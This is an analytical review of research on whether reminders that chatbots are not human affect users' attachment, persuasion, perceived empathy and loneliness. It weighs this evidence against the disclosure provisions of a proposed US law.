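Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University, think that reminding users a chatbot is not human could harm them. They published an opinion paper, "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky", in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes the argument, and Higley's interview with Campos-Castillo adds some of the steps in their reasoning.

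Laws that require reminders assume people will grow less attached if they remember that the chatbot is not human. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo reply that attached users already know this. People confide in a chatbot partly because it is not human and so will not judge them or repeat what they say at school or work. Confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken. It could also distress a lonely user by pointing out that the companion easing their loneliness is not a person. In the most extreme case, a user told that the companion cannot be reached in this reality might want to leave this reality to join it.

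Data and the Reddit accounts both support the claim that users who become attached to a chatbot already know it is a machine. Laestadius limits the claim to users who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". Wongbandue, who met Big sis Billie on an ordinary messaging service, may not have been one of them.

There is also some evidence that people confide in chatbots because a machine will not judge them. One of the Reddit users said it was easier to talk because no real person was there to judge. But it is an inference that a reminder would lead people to confide more. A user who chose the chatbot because it is not human has already acted on that fact, so a reminder would have to work by bringing it back to mind at the right moment. That may happen, but it could just as well make the user step back, as lawmakers want. The argument holds only if a reminder is too familiar to weaken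 attachment yet vivid enough to increase confiding or cause distress. These claims can all be true, but evidence that users already know they are talking to a machine does not establish that a reminder would increase confiding or cause distress.

Decades of research on human relationships support the next claim, that confiding strengthens attachment, but the evidence from chatbots is mixed. In the year-long study by Zhang and colleagues, people who confided more at the start did not go on to use chatbots significantly more intensively or more for companionship. However, people who used chatbots intensively at the start confided more a year later. These results weaken the claim but don't refute it, because the study measured use, which is only a rough substitute for attachment, and confiding might already have increased use before the first survey. In a four-week trial, *Neural steering vectors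 reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that emotional conversations deepened attachment.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite the "bittersweet paradox of emotional connection with AI" as evidence that reminders can sadden people. The phrase comes from recent research on users who take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it is not human. These users know what the chatbot is, whether or not anything has reminded them. It seems reasonable to expect a reminder to sharpen their sadness for a while, particularly if it arrived just after they had described being lonely, but the research doesn't measure that. Campos-Castillo expects reminders to carry less risk when the subject of the conversation is not emotionally intense.

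The warning about users who want to join the chatbot has the least evidence behind it. Campos-Castillo points to a final message from a young person who died by suicide, and to the phrase "I will shift" in Sewell's and Juliana's journals. These cases show that a user can form such a wish, but not that a reminder caused or strengthened it. Campos-Castillo told Higley that outside stress might cause both the wish and the chatbot use. A single case in which the wish followed a reminder would be better evidence, though still weak. Still, the possible harm is serious enough that lawmakers could reasonably want the warning tested before they require frequent reminders for everyone.

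Laestadius and Campos-Castillo criticise regular reminders, so their objection also applies less to the reported version of the bill, which gives the non-human notice only once, before the user has confided anything in that conversation. The non-professional notice would still recur, and users could see its statement that the chatbot provides no psychological services while they are describing a suicidal thought. That notice at least directs them to a licensed professional, whereas the non-human notice doesn't direct them to anyone.

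The wording of the disclosure matters for the same reason. Unlike the GUARD Act's notice, New York's sentence about emotion corrects the belief that the chatbot cares. If attachment depends on that belief, New York's reminder should weaken the attachment more, but it should also hurt lonely users more, because the belief comforts them.

### Where a reminder could still help

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and they want research on when to send or withhold them. The strongest case for reminders is for people who, unlike the users they describe, do not know that the chatbot is a machine.

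Young children seem most likely to learn something from the notice, since they may still be working out which things are alive. None of the studies here measured how many such children there are. Namvarpour and colleagues looked for writers aged 13 and over, and the Character.AI surveys covered only adults. A written banner would also not help a child who cannot yet read.

A plain statement could also help adults whose illness or confusion leaves them unsure whether a person is replying, as it might have helped Wongbandue. It would do less for someone with the delusion that a conscious being lives inside the software, because that user can agree that the being is not human and still believe it exists.

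Reminders might help people who lose themselves in long sessions, even if they already know the chatbot is not human. One Reddit user kept choosing the chatbot over studying for exams they knew were close. Another sometimes could not tell whether a remembered event had happened in a chat or in ordinary life. An interruption might have helped both, but a message suggesting a break would interrupt them just as well, without telling a lonely person that their companion is not human.

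### Who the studies leave out

The way researchers recruit participants weakens the evidence that users already know they are talking to a machine. Zhang and colleagues recruited self-identified Character.AI users who had talked to at least three of its chatbots. Someone who believed that a chatbot was a woman in New York would not answer an advertisement for chatbot users. Such surveys will therefore find few deceived people, however many there are, and their results cannot be extended to people who meet a chatbot persona on a social network.

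Companion users who take part in studies may also differ from those who don't. Smith and colleagues note that most research in the field relies on small convenience samples or self-selected current users. In the year-long study, only 439 of 1,182 participants answered the second survey, mainly because many had left the recruitment site. Those who returned had been less happy at the start and had used chatbots less intensively. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but only for those they had measured. Nguyen and colleagues took their conversations from people who had answered the survey by Hwang and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

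Relying on what people say about themselves is also a problem. They answer surveys at calm moments, when they can easily report that a chatbot is software. Their answers reveal little about what they have in mind two hours into an emotional conversation. Some may also hide what they believe. Namvarpour and colleagues found that users feared being judged for relying on AI companions. Admitting that they believe the companion is conscious would be even more embarrassing.

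None of these surveys compares people who saw a non-human notice with similar people who did not. Character.AI revised its disclaimers soon after Zhang and colleagues began their year-long study, so most participants had probably seen a statement much like the one the GUARD Act would require.

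## Experiments that tell people they are talking to an AI

Researchers test the effect of a notice by randomly assigning people to groups, giving every group the same chatbot or text, and telling only some groups that the words come from an AI. The card, banner or sentence that tells them is an identity label, the experimental version of a non-human notice. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so researchers can attribute a difference in their later answers to the label.

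The measured effect of a disclosure depends on what the comparison group is told. Some researchers tell that group nothing, which tests the choice lawmakers face between a notice and no notice. Others falsely tell it that a human is writing. That comparison suggests how a notice could affect a deceived user, but it overstates the effect on anyone who had already guessed the truth.

### A label on a persuasive chatbot

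The experiment closest to the GUARD Act's opening notice is about politics rather than companionship. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether a label makes a chatbot less persuasive in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They recruited 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, just before a European rule took effect that requires telling people when they are talking to an AI.

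Each participant rated their support for one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy on behalf of a campaign, and rated the policy again. The chatbot had instructions to rely on facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The server that ran it never received participants' group assignments, so the chatbot could not adapt its arguments to the label.

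One group saw no label. Before the chat, a second group saw a card for at least ten seconds. It said that their partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person", and a banner with a similar message then stayed above and below the conversation throughout. The third group's card also stated the position the chatbot would defend, warned that its goal was to change their opinion, and showed the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide that goal.

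Support rose by 12.6 points in the group without a label, by 13.1 points in the group with the AI label, and by 6.3 points in the group that also learned the chatbot's intent. After the researchers adjusted for people's starting attitudes, the difference between the group without a label and the group with only the AI label shrank to 0.06 points.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether the label had any meaningful effect. An ordinary significance test cannot establish that a label does nothing, because a small or noisy study can also fail to find an effect. Before collecting any data, they set 3.7 points in either direction as the smallest difference they would treat as meaningful. The results ruled out a difference that large, because the 90 percent confidence interval for the label's effect ran from a reduction of 2.0 points to an increase of 2.1. The threshold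 is rather generous, at almost 30 percent of the shift in the unlabelled group, but the results also rule out somewhat smaller differences. The label probably removed no more than about a sixth of the chatbot's influence, and may have removed none.

Two other measures are slightly more relevant to how people relate to a chatbot. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards it from 0 to 100, and the labelled group was 1.35 points warmer. The interval makes a drop in warmth of more than about one point unlikely. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 whether the chatbot had tried to manipulate them, and the groups differed by only 0.05 points. Both differences passed equivalence tests, with thresholds of 5.2 points for warmth and 0.4 points for manipulation.

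The likely explanation is that participants already knew they were talking to an AI. When the researchers asked them afterwards whom they had talked with, 98 to 99 percent in every group, including the one without a label, chose an AI chatbot. Nearly 30 percent of the unlabeled group falsely remembered seeing a label. Because the question came at the end, some participants may have worked out the answer only during the chat.

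Inattention does not explain the result, because 97.8 percent of the people who saw the AI label recalled it correctly. The third group's answers also suggest this, since text on the same card changed people's attitudes when it contained information that was new to them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar loss of influence when people see a chatbot as politically slanted.

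Learning the chatbot's intent also made people feel 5.0 points colder towards it than the AI label alone did, and more inclined to call it manipulative. A comparable statement for a companion app might be that its maker designed it to keep users talking. Section 5(c) does not require such a statement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result for a political campaign also may not apply to a product that people enjoy using.

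### Persuasion when people think a human is involved

If labels fail only because people already know they are dealing with an AI, they should work better on people who don't know. The experiment in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) included more of these people because it used written messages instead of a live chat. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI model wrote it and others that a human policy expert did, and they didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

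In the group that was not told who wrote the message, 39 percent thought a human had written it and 31 percent thought an AI had. The AI label could therefore correct a common mistake, yet it made a difference of only 0.11 points to a persuasive effect that averaged 9.74 points. The label could still have affected the mistaken readers without changing that average much. If it had cut persuasion by 4 points among the 39 percent and had no effect on anyone else, the overall drop would have been about 1.6 points, which is within the experiment's margin of error.

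Comparing the AI label with the human label is a stronger test, because about nine in ten people believed the label they saw. Messages with the AI label were 1.04 points less persuasive. Chance could explain that difference, but the data also fit a true loss of almost 3 points. Older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. Both labels used the word "expert", which may have made the AI seem more credible, so messages labeled simply "AI-generated" might be less persuasive.

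Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that disclosure had no effect in live conversation either. Their chatbot argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief they held that most experts reject. The researchers told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was an "expert". In the second group, 45 percent later described their partner in words that showed they thought it was human, while 21 percent suspected an AI. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups.

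A newer experiment with a similar method found the opposite. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited British and American adults with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and had a chatbot dispute a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points among people who knew they were arguing with an AI, and by 5.9 points more among those who thought their partner was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The people who thought their partner was human also saw that partner as more neutral, which statistically accounted for much of the difference.

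Some of that gap may come from how the researchers built their sample. They added typing delays and spelling mistakes to make the deception convincing, then excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. This may have left the human-label group more trusting than the AI group, which had no such exclusions. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but the researchers did not measure gullibility. Ballot and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the conflict with the earlier result: people may care more about the source when their health is at stake, and attitudes towards chatbots may have become more negative.

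Other health research gives their result some support. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which the label "AI-written" made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect. Across topics, however, any loss of persuasiveness looks small. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants, in which AI and human sources changed attitudes and behaviour about equally. AI sources were less effective only at changing what people intended to do.

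### Sympathy from a machine

Labels have had a more consistent effect on how people receive sympathy. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak compared replies written by an AI with replies written by people. According to USC Marshall, the researchers' business school, the AI's replies made recipients feel more heard, but recipients felt less heard once they learned that a message came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that, in this experiment, people felt equally heard by both kinds of reply when both were accurately labelled.

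*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-generated reply, which the researchers attributed to either a human or an AI. They rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The gap came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected, without being told, that an AI had helped with a "human" reply also valued it less.

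That last finding matters for the GUARD Act because it suggests that the effect comes from people's belief that they are talking to an AI, however they came to believe it. Someone who already knows that a companion is software has presumably discounted its sympathy, so a notice would have little further effect.

Later work has repeated the basic result. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* calls it the "label effect", and the review *AI-Generated Empathy* describes how people rate the AI's wording as more empathic but rate a text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. It is less clear that feeling less cared for would loosen an existing bond, because participants in these experiments were judging replies from a stranger.

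An AI label can also make support easier to accept. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six experiments on minor hurts, such as a rude comment, with 3,341 employed American adults. In the first three, people who received support from an AI, or believed they had, were less afraid of being judged than those with a human supporter, and their well-being improved more as a result. In the other three, people expected little empathy from an AI, so its replies exceeded their expectations, and they rated the support as more effective. These results and those of Rubin and colleagues could both be right, since Rubin and colleagues asked how empathic a reply seemed, not how embarrassed the recipient felt.

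### Confiding and buying

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue against reminders partly on the grounds that people confide in chatbots because a machine will not judge them. Raveendhran and Foulk's finding about judgment supports this claim, but they measured how people felt after receiving support, not how much they revealed. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also say in MSUToday (2026) that more confiding would expose users to greater privacy risks.

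One small experiment did measure confiding, however, and found that people disclosed more to a chatbot introduced as human. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues had 22 adults talk to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. The participants wrote more to Sam and found that conversation more comforting. Most suspected that both were chatbots, so the introduction apparently changed their behaviour without changing what they believed.

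That result is fragile because the study had only 22 participants. The questions were also fairly mild, covering work, health, social life and goals. Raveendhran and Foulk cite an older experiment in which people were more willing to give sensitive information to a virtual interviewer than to a human one. People may open up more to a human about ordinary matters and more to a machine about shameful ones, but none of these studies tested that directly. If that is true, a notice could make people confide less about ordinary matters and more about shameful ones.

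*Flexibility in Chatbot Identity Perception* (Göldi, 2024) cites customer-service research in which identifying a chatbot as a machine reduced efficiency and customer retention. Telling customers clearly what the chatbot could do lessened the problem. Customers have practical reasons to want a person, who might know more or have more authority to fix something, and these reasons have little to do with loneliness.

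### Reminders for people who already know

Göldi, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, tested reminders in a setting closer to a companion app. He had 145 people discuss their personal goals for at least five minutes and 14 exchanges with a chatbot that flattered them excessively. The chatbot reminded one group that it was a machine and encouraged another to experience it as a person. It told a third group that they could switch between the two views whenever they liked. Göldi expected the third reminder to help people enjoy the praise but dismiss it as machine output when it began to make them doubt themselves.

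The three groups enjoyed the conversation about equally. People in the machine-reminder group do seem to have noticed the reminder, since they tended to explain the chatbot's behaviour in technical terms afterwards. Within the third group, people who already believed they could switch views enjoyed the chat more. These results are weak evidence about notices. Each group had only about 48 people, so Göldi could have missed a moderate difference, and every group received some kind of reminder, so he did not measure enjoyment without one.

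In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) tested a much longer message than a banner. They randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes, or no video. The first video explained that language models generate text by predicting the next word, the second presented them as tools for everyday tasks, and the third presented them as companions that could connect with people. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, to what extent language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

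The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups combined. The machine and tool videos did not lower it. People who watched no video already averaged 2.44, so ratings had limited room to fall, though heavy users of companion apps might start higher. Still, several minutes on how the software works did not reduce belief in its mental life, so a single sentence on a screen seems unlikely to, particularly in an app whose marketing and characters constantly present it as a companion.

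Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 new participants, who also answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious AI system. The videos did not change how much people relied on its answers overall. But when the answers contained inconsistencies, people who had seen the machine video relied on them less. A reminder of how the software works may therefore help people notice errors without otherwise changing their behaviour.

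People can also warm to a chatbot when they know it is an AI. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues told all their participants that they would be talking to AI systems. In the largest preregistered part of the work, 100 people each talked to two chatbots, and they felt closer to the one that mirrored their own personality than to the one with the opposite traits. The researchers did not vary this disclosure, so they could not measure its effect.

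### When a label makes a difference

These results suggest that a label has little effect unless it corrects a false belief. The table compares the experiments with this pattern.

| Experiment | Comparison with the AI label | Belief without the AI label | Difference the AI label made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No label | 98% knew it was an AI | No meaningful change in attitudes or warmth |
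| Gallegos and colleagues | No label | 39% thought a human wrote the text | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Boissin and colleagues | "Expert" | At least 45% thought it was human | No detectable change in beliefs |
| Ballot and colleagues | Human label | Doubters excluded | Less change in beliefs |
| Rubin and colleagues | Human label | Some suspected AI help | Replies seemed less empathic |
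| Warren-Smith and colleagues | Human label | Most suspected a chatbot | People wrote less |

The idea that disclosure has an effect when it corrects a false belief fits the results of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr and of Rubin and colleagues. But Gallegos and Boissin and their colleagues corrected false beliefs without any detectable effect. Perhaps the false belief has to matter for what is being measured. The evidence for a drug-import policy is equally good whoever presents it, but "I feel for you" means something different if nobody is there to feel it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as less empathic and less reliable when they thought an AI was involved, but just as easy to understand. Empathy and reliability depend partly on who wrote the advice, while readers can judge clarity from the text alone.

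Results on images also fit this version of the rule. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced people's belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. A picture that looks like a photograph can seem to prove that an event happened, and a label removes that apparent proof. The result of Ballot and colleagues fits less well because their chatbot also argued from facts, though their participants may have relied on a neutral source to decide which facts to trust.

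The experiment with Chatbot D12 and Sam is the exception, because the introduction affected people even though they mostly saw through it. If larger studies confirm that result, a label could influence people by setting a tone as well as by informing them. A notice might then affect users who already know they are talking to an AI, and repeating it could have some effect after all.

For now, the evidence supports a notice most clearly in cases like that of Thongbue Wongbandue, whose plan depended on a woman being there to meet him. It gives much less reason to expect an effect on users who have known for months that their companion is software. That second conclusion is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments gave or withheld an identity label among people who were both well informed and emotionally attached. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested informed people on political persuasion,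 and Rubin and colleagues tested emotional support with people they had misled.

### What a single session leaves open

Attachment takes time to form, and most of these conversations lasted minutes. Warmth towards a campaign's chatbot after a few rounds is a poor measure of the attachment that makes someone miss a companion when the app goes down. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a single exposure to a relationship-seeking chatbot had no effect a month later, so a one-day experiment could easily miss both an attachment and any effect a notice had on it.

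The participants were also unlike the people lawmakers worry about most. They were adults, and many came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Gallegos and colleagues note that its members are relatively familiar with AI-generated text. Ballot and colleagues accepted only people who had used a chatbot. These experiments do not estimate the effects of disclosure on children or adults with dementia.

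A notice could protect people largely by prompting them to leave, but paid participants have little reason to do so. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation before people could continue, and only one person left the study with the plain AI card on the screen. On a messaging service, where users lose nothing by leaving, a deceived user who read the same card might close the window at once. The experiment could not have detected that benefit.

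No one in these studies saw a notice every half hour. The UK banner stayed on screen throughout a short chat rather than interrupting a long one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even their statement of intent, which worked, might become less effective as people get used to it.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns regular users of a companion app to see recurring non-human notices or none, then tracks their attachment and well-being. Researchers at the University of British Columbia who study chatbot addiction think reminders within the chat could help, according to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), which also quotes the view that some users do not know chatbots are not real. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, however, expect the same reminders to fail or do harm.

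## Trials over several weeks: what changes attachment

Trials in which people talked to a chatbot regularly for two to five weeks give better evidence about attachment than single sessions do. None of these trials tested a disclosure notice, but they are relevant to the GUARD Act because the participants knew they were using an AI. Any attachment therefore formed despite that knowledge, and differences between the groups must have had some other cause.

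### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute built a chatbot whose friendliness they could turn up or down, and they report the results in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied what they call relationship-seeking: jokes, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience, increasingly personal talk about itself, and expressions of interest in the user.

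Kirk and colleagues produced this behaviour by steering the model rather than through written instructions, which a participant can undo by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. A language model turns the text of a conversation into long lists of numbers and computes its next words from them. The researchers used about 16,000 pairs of example replies, one warm and one reserved, to train another list of numbers, called the steering vector. Adding the vector to the model's numbers partway through the computation makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes reserved replies more likely. Adding half of it has a weaker effect. When simulated users asked for a different style mid-conversation, the steered model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that relied on written instructions.

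The researchers applied the vector to Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B at five strengths: fully subtracted, half subtracted, absent, half added and fully added. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the five versions and asked them to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed their own lives or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of the participants, 1,820 reached the final session.

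### More attachment, less appeal

Every Friday, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with seven statements. The main one measured separation distress, or how sad they felt that the week's conversations with the AI had ended. The others covered feeling understood, relying on the chatbot (for example, by acting on its advice) and feeling comfortable confiding in it. All seven mentioned "the AI" or "this AI", so the survey itself reminded participants each week that they were talking to an AI.

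People who used the two warm versions scored higher on all four measures than people who used the two cold ones: by 10.3 points for feeling understood, 6.0 for separation distress, 2.7 for reliance and 2.5 for confiding. But the warm versions lost much of their appeal over time. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to research on addiction, in which people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less.

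The comparison is suggestive, but the attachment was mild. Average scores for separation distress, feeling understood and reliance were between 42 and 50, so the typical participant slightly disagreed with the statements. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot, and some of it may have been ordinary sadness about an ending. Participants felt less understood as the month went on, and this decline was faster with the warm versions.

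A behavioural test gave a less clear result than the survey. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. 44 percent said goodbye, though it took extra time for no extra pay. The warm and cold groups did not differ significantly, partly because unusually many people said goodbye to the coldest version. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as in a separate trial with a single conversation, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

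Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23 percent of participants came to like the chatbot less while growing sadder about stopping. Compared with a cold chatbot and political topics, a warm chatbot and emotional topics produced one more such person for every 11 participants. The classification used only the direction of each person's trends, so it includes people whose feelings barely changed and does not measure how many users were emotionally dependent.

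Attachment was highest with half the warmth vector added and lower at full strength, perhaps because people found the warmest version excessive. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale, where 0.5 is half the vector. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.28, so ordinary assistants may already be fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

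Talking about personal matters instead of policy raised reliance by 8.6 points and confiding by 6.7, both more than warmth did. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it.

The warm versions also changed what people believed. Participants who used them rated their chatbot 14 points closer to a friend than a tool. They also rated AI assistants in general 11 points higher on whether they seem conscious and 5 points higher on whether they have real consciousness or feelings. The GUARD Act's notice that a chatbot is not human does not contradict any of these beliefs.

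### Heavier use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of other chatbot features. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The trial produced more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day.

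In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. An earlier summary, MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, had linked personal conversations to more loneliness but less emotional dependence at moderate levels of use, so accounts based on the first version can conflict with the revision. This null result is a useful check on the steering trial, because an expressive voice is also designed to make a chatbot more engaging. But with only about 109 people in each of the nine groups, the researchers could easily have missed differences as small as those Kirk and colleagues found.

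People who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier, spent less time with other people and showed more emotional dependence, whichever version they had. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that these associations were small. Participants also chose how long to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, so long sessions may make people dependent, or lonely and dependent people may choose long sessions.

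*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased social use of chatbots predicted greater loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, people who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on how connected they felt.

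### Seeing the chatbot as human-like

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. They called Replika a "companion chatbot" in the instructions and asked in later surveys whether "the Replika chatbot" could feel pain or love. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the reported effect on their relationships.

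Within the Replika group, people who had wanted company at the start tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, attributing more feeling, agency and consciousness to it. Those who saw it as more human-like also said that using it had a greater effect on their relationships with friends and family, mostly for the better. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that seeing the chatbot as human-like partly explains how wanting company leads to an effect on relationships.

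If the researchers are right that a chatbot has more influence on people who see it as human-like, a notice that made it seem less human-like might weaken that influence. But they did not assign people to see Replika as more or less human-like, and the same people rated both how human-like the app was and how it affected them socially. Players who attributed more of a mind to their word games also reported larger social effects from them, which suggests that some people give higher ratings on every question. Seeing the chatbot as human-like made no detectable difference on the separate scale of social health.

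The Replika users did not form much of a habit either. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using the app, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players. The participants were paid volunteers, so the result may not apply as well to people who seek out a companion, but it is evidence against the idea that three weeks of daily contact will make almost anyone attached.

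Other trials described by Guingrich and Graziano also had mixed results. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to use ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for social and emotional conversations for five weeks, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. Attachment rose significantly in the first group, but dependency did not. In a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis, 118 people talked to an older chatbot called Mitsuku seven times in three weeks. They liked it less over time, confided in it less and did not come to see it as a friend. The contrast suggests that the chatbot's abilities matter, although the two trials also differed in length, tasks and participants.

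### Chatbots, strangers and dinner alone

Two trials reported in detail in 2026 measured loneliness more than attachment, but they help show whether attachment to a chatbot brings the benefits of attachment to a person.

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a two-week trial with 296 students in their first semester of university. The students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, messaged a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a short journal entry each day. Loneliness fell by about 9 percent among those who texted a fellow student and by about 2 percent in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Li told Crisis Now that Sam had to use emojis and "chat like a first year". But published accounts describe the task as messaging a chatbot and mention no attempt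 to pass Sam off as a student, so the participants presumably knew Sam was not human.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after writing in a journal. But students were more likely to return the empathy when their partner was a person. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Li suggests that supporting someone else makes people feel they matter. The human partners also met in person, as Metko notes in the newsletter BrainPost, so a simpler possibility is that these first-year students benefited from gaining an acquaintance on campus, whatever they texted about. After the trial, students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine, followed by those with the chatbot and then those with the journal.

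In the largest trial, regular personal conversations with AI made people slightly worse off, or at least moved every kind of outcome in that direction. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a working paper from the research network CESifo, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The people assigned to talk to AI became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group rated its conversations as more pleasant than the control group did.

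*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the plan for the trial, reports that 8,000 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which is so small that few participants would notice it. The control group also had no comparable daily task. Thinking about one's problems every day might lower a person's mood with or without an AI, and the researchers had listed rumination in advance as a possible explanation. A journaling group like Li's would have helped to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of daily reflection.

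Participants in the French trial would have known they were talking to an AI, because the instructions in the trial's *Questionnaire* told them to talk to a generative AI assistant and named ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral as examples. The questionnaire has no attachment scale. It includes questions about whether people have an intimate, romantic or friendly relationship with an AI, and how much money they would want for giving up AI for a week, but neither question measures how strong a bond is.

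### Does design matter more than labelling?

A legislator who wanted to reduce attachment might reasonably conclude that limiting how chatbots behave would do more than requiring them to disclose that they are not human. The best reason to think so is the steering trial, in which people with a warmer chatbot became more attached even though all the participants knew they were talking to an AI. In the one-session experiments, reminding people that a chatbot was an AI changed little when they already knew.

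That conclusion is plausible, but no trial has compared the two directly. Everyone in the steering trial knew the chatbot was an AI, so the trial shows that this knowledge does not prevent attachment, but not how much stronger the attachment would have been without it. The effects of design were also modest and limited to some features. Memory had little effect in the steering trial, and an expressive voice had no detectable effect in the trial by Fang and colleagues. The 6-point difference in separation distress is not comparable to the near-zero effect of a label on political persuasion, because they measure different things after very different amounts of contact.

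It is also unclear which behaviour a law should limit. The steering vector changed humour, displays of emotion and claims of lived experience together, so the trial cannot show which of them increased attachment. Section 5(c) might restrict claims of lived experience, because a chatbot that describes its childhood is arguably claiming to be human, which the bill prohibits at least when a user asks. The notice provisions would not restrict humour or displays of emotion.

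A notice could also reduce attachment by shortening sessions, without changing anyone's beliefs. The steering trial could not have detected this because its conversations lasted five to ten minutes, so they ended before the 30-minute reminder in the bill as introduced would have appeared. Heavier users fared worse in the trial by Fang and colleagues, so shortening sessions might help if the extra time partly caused this.

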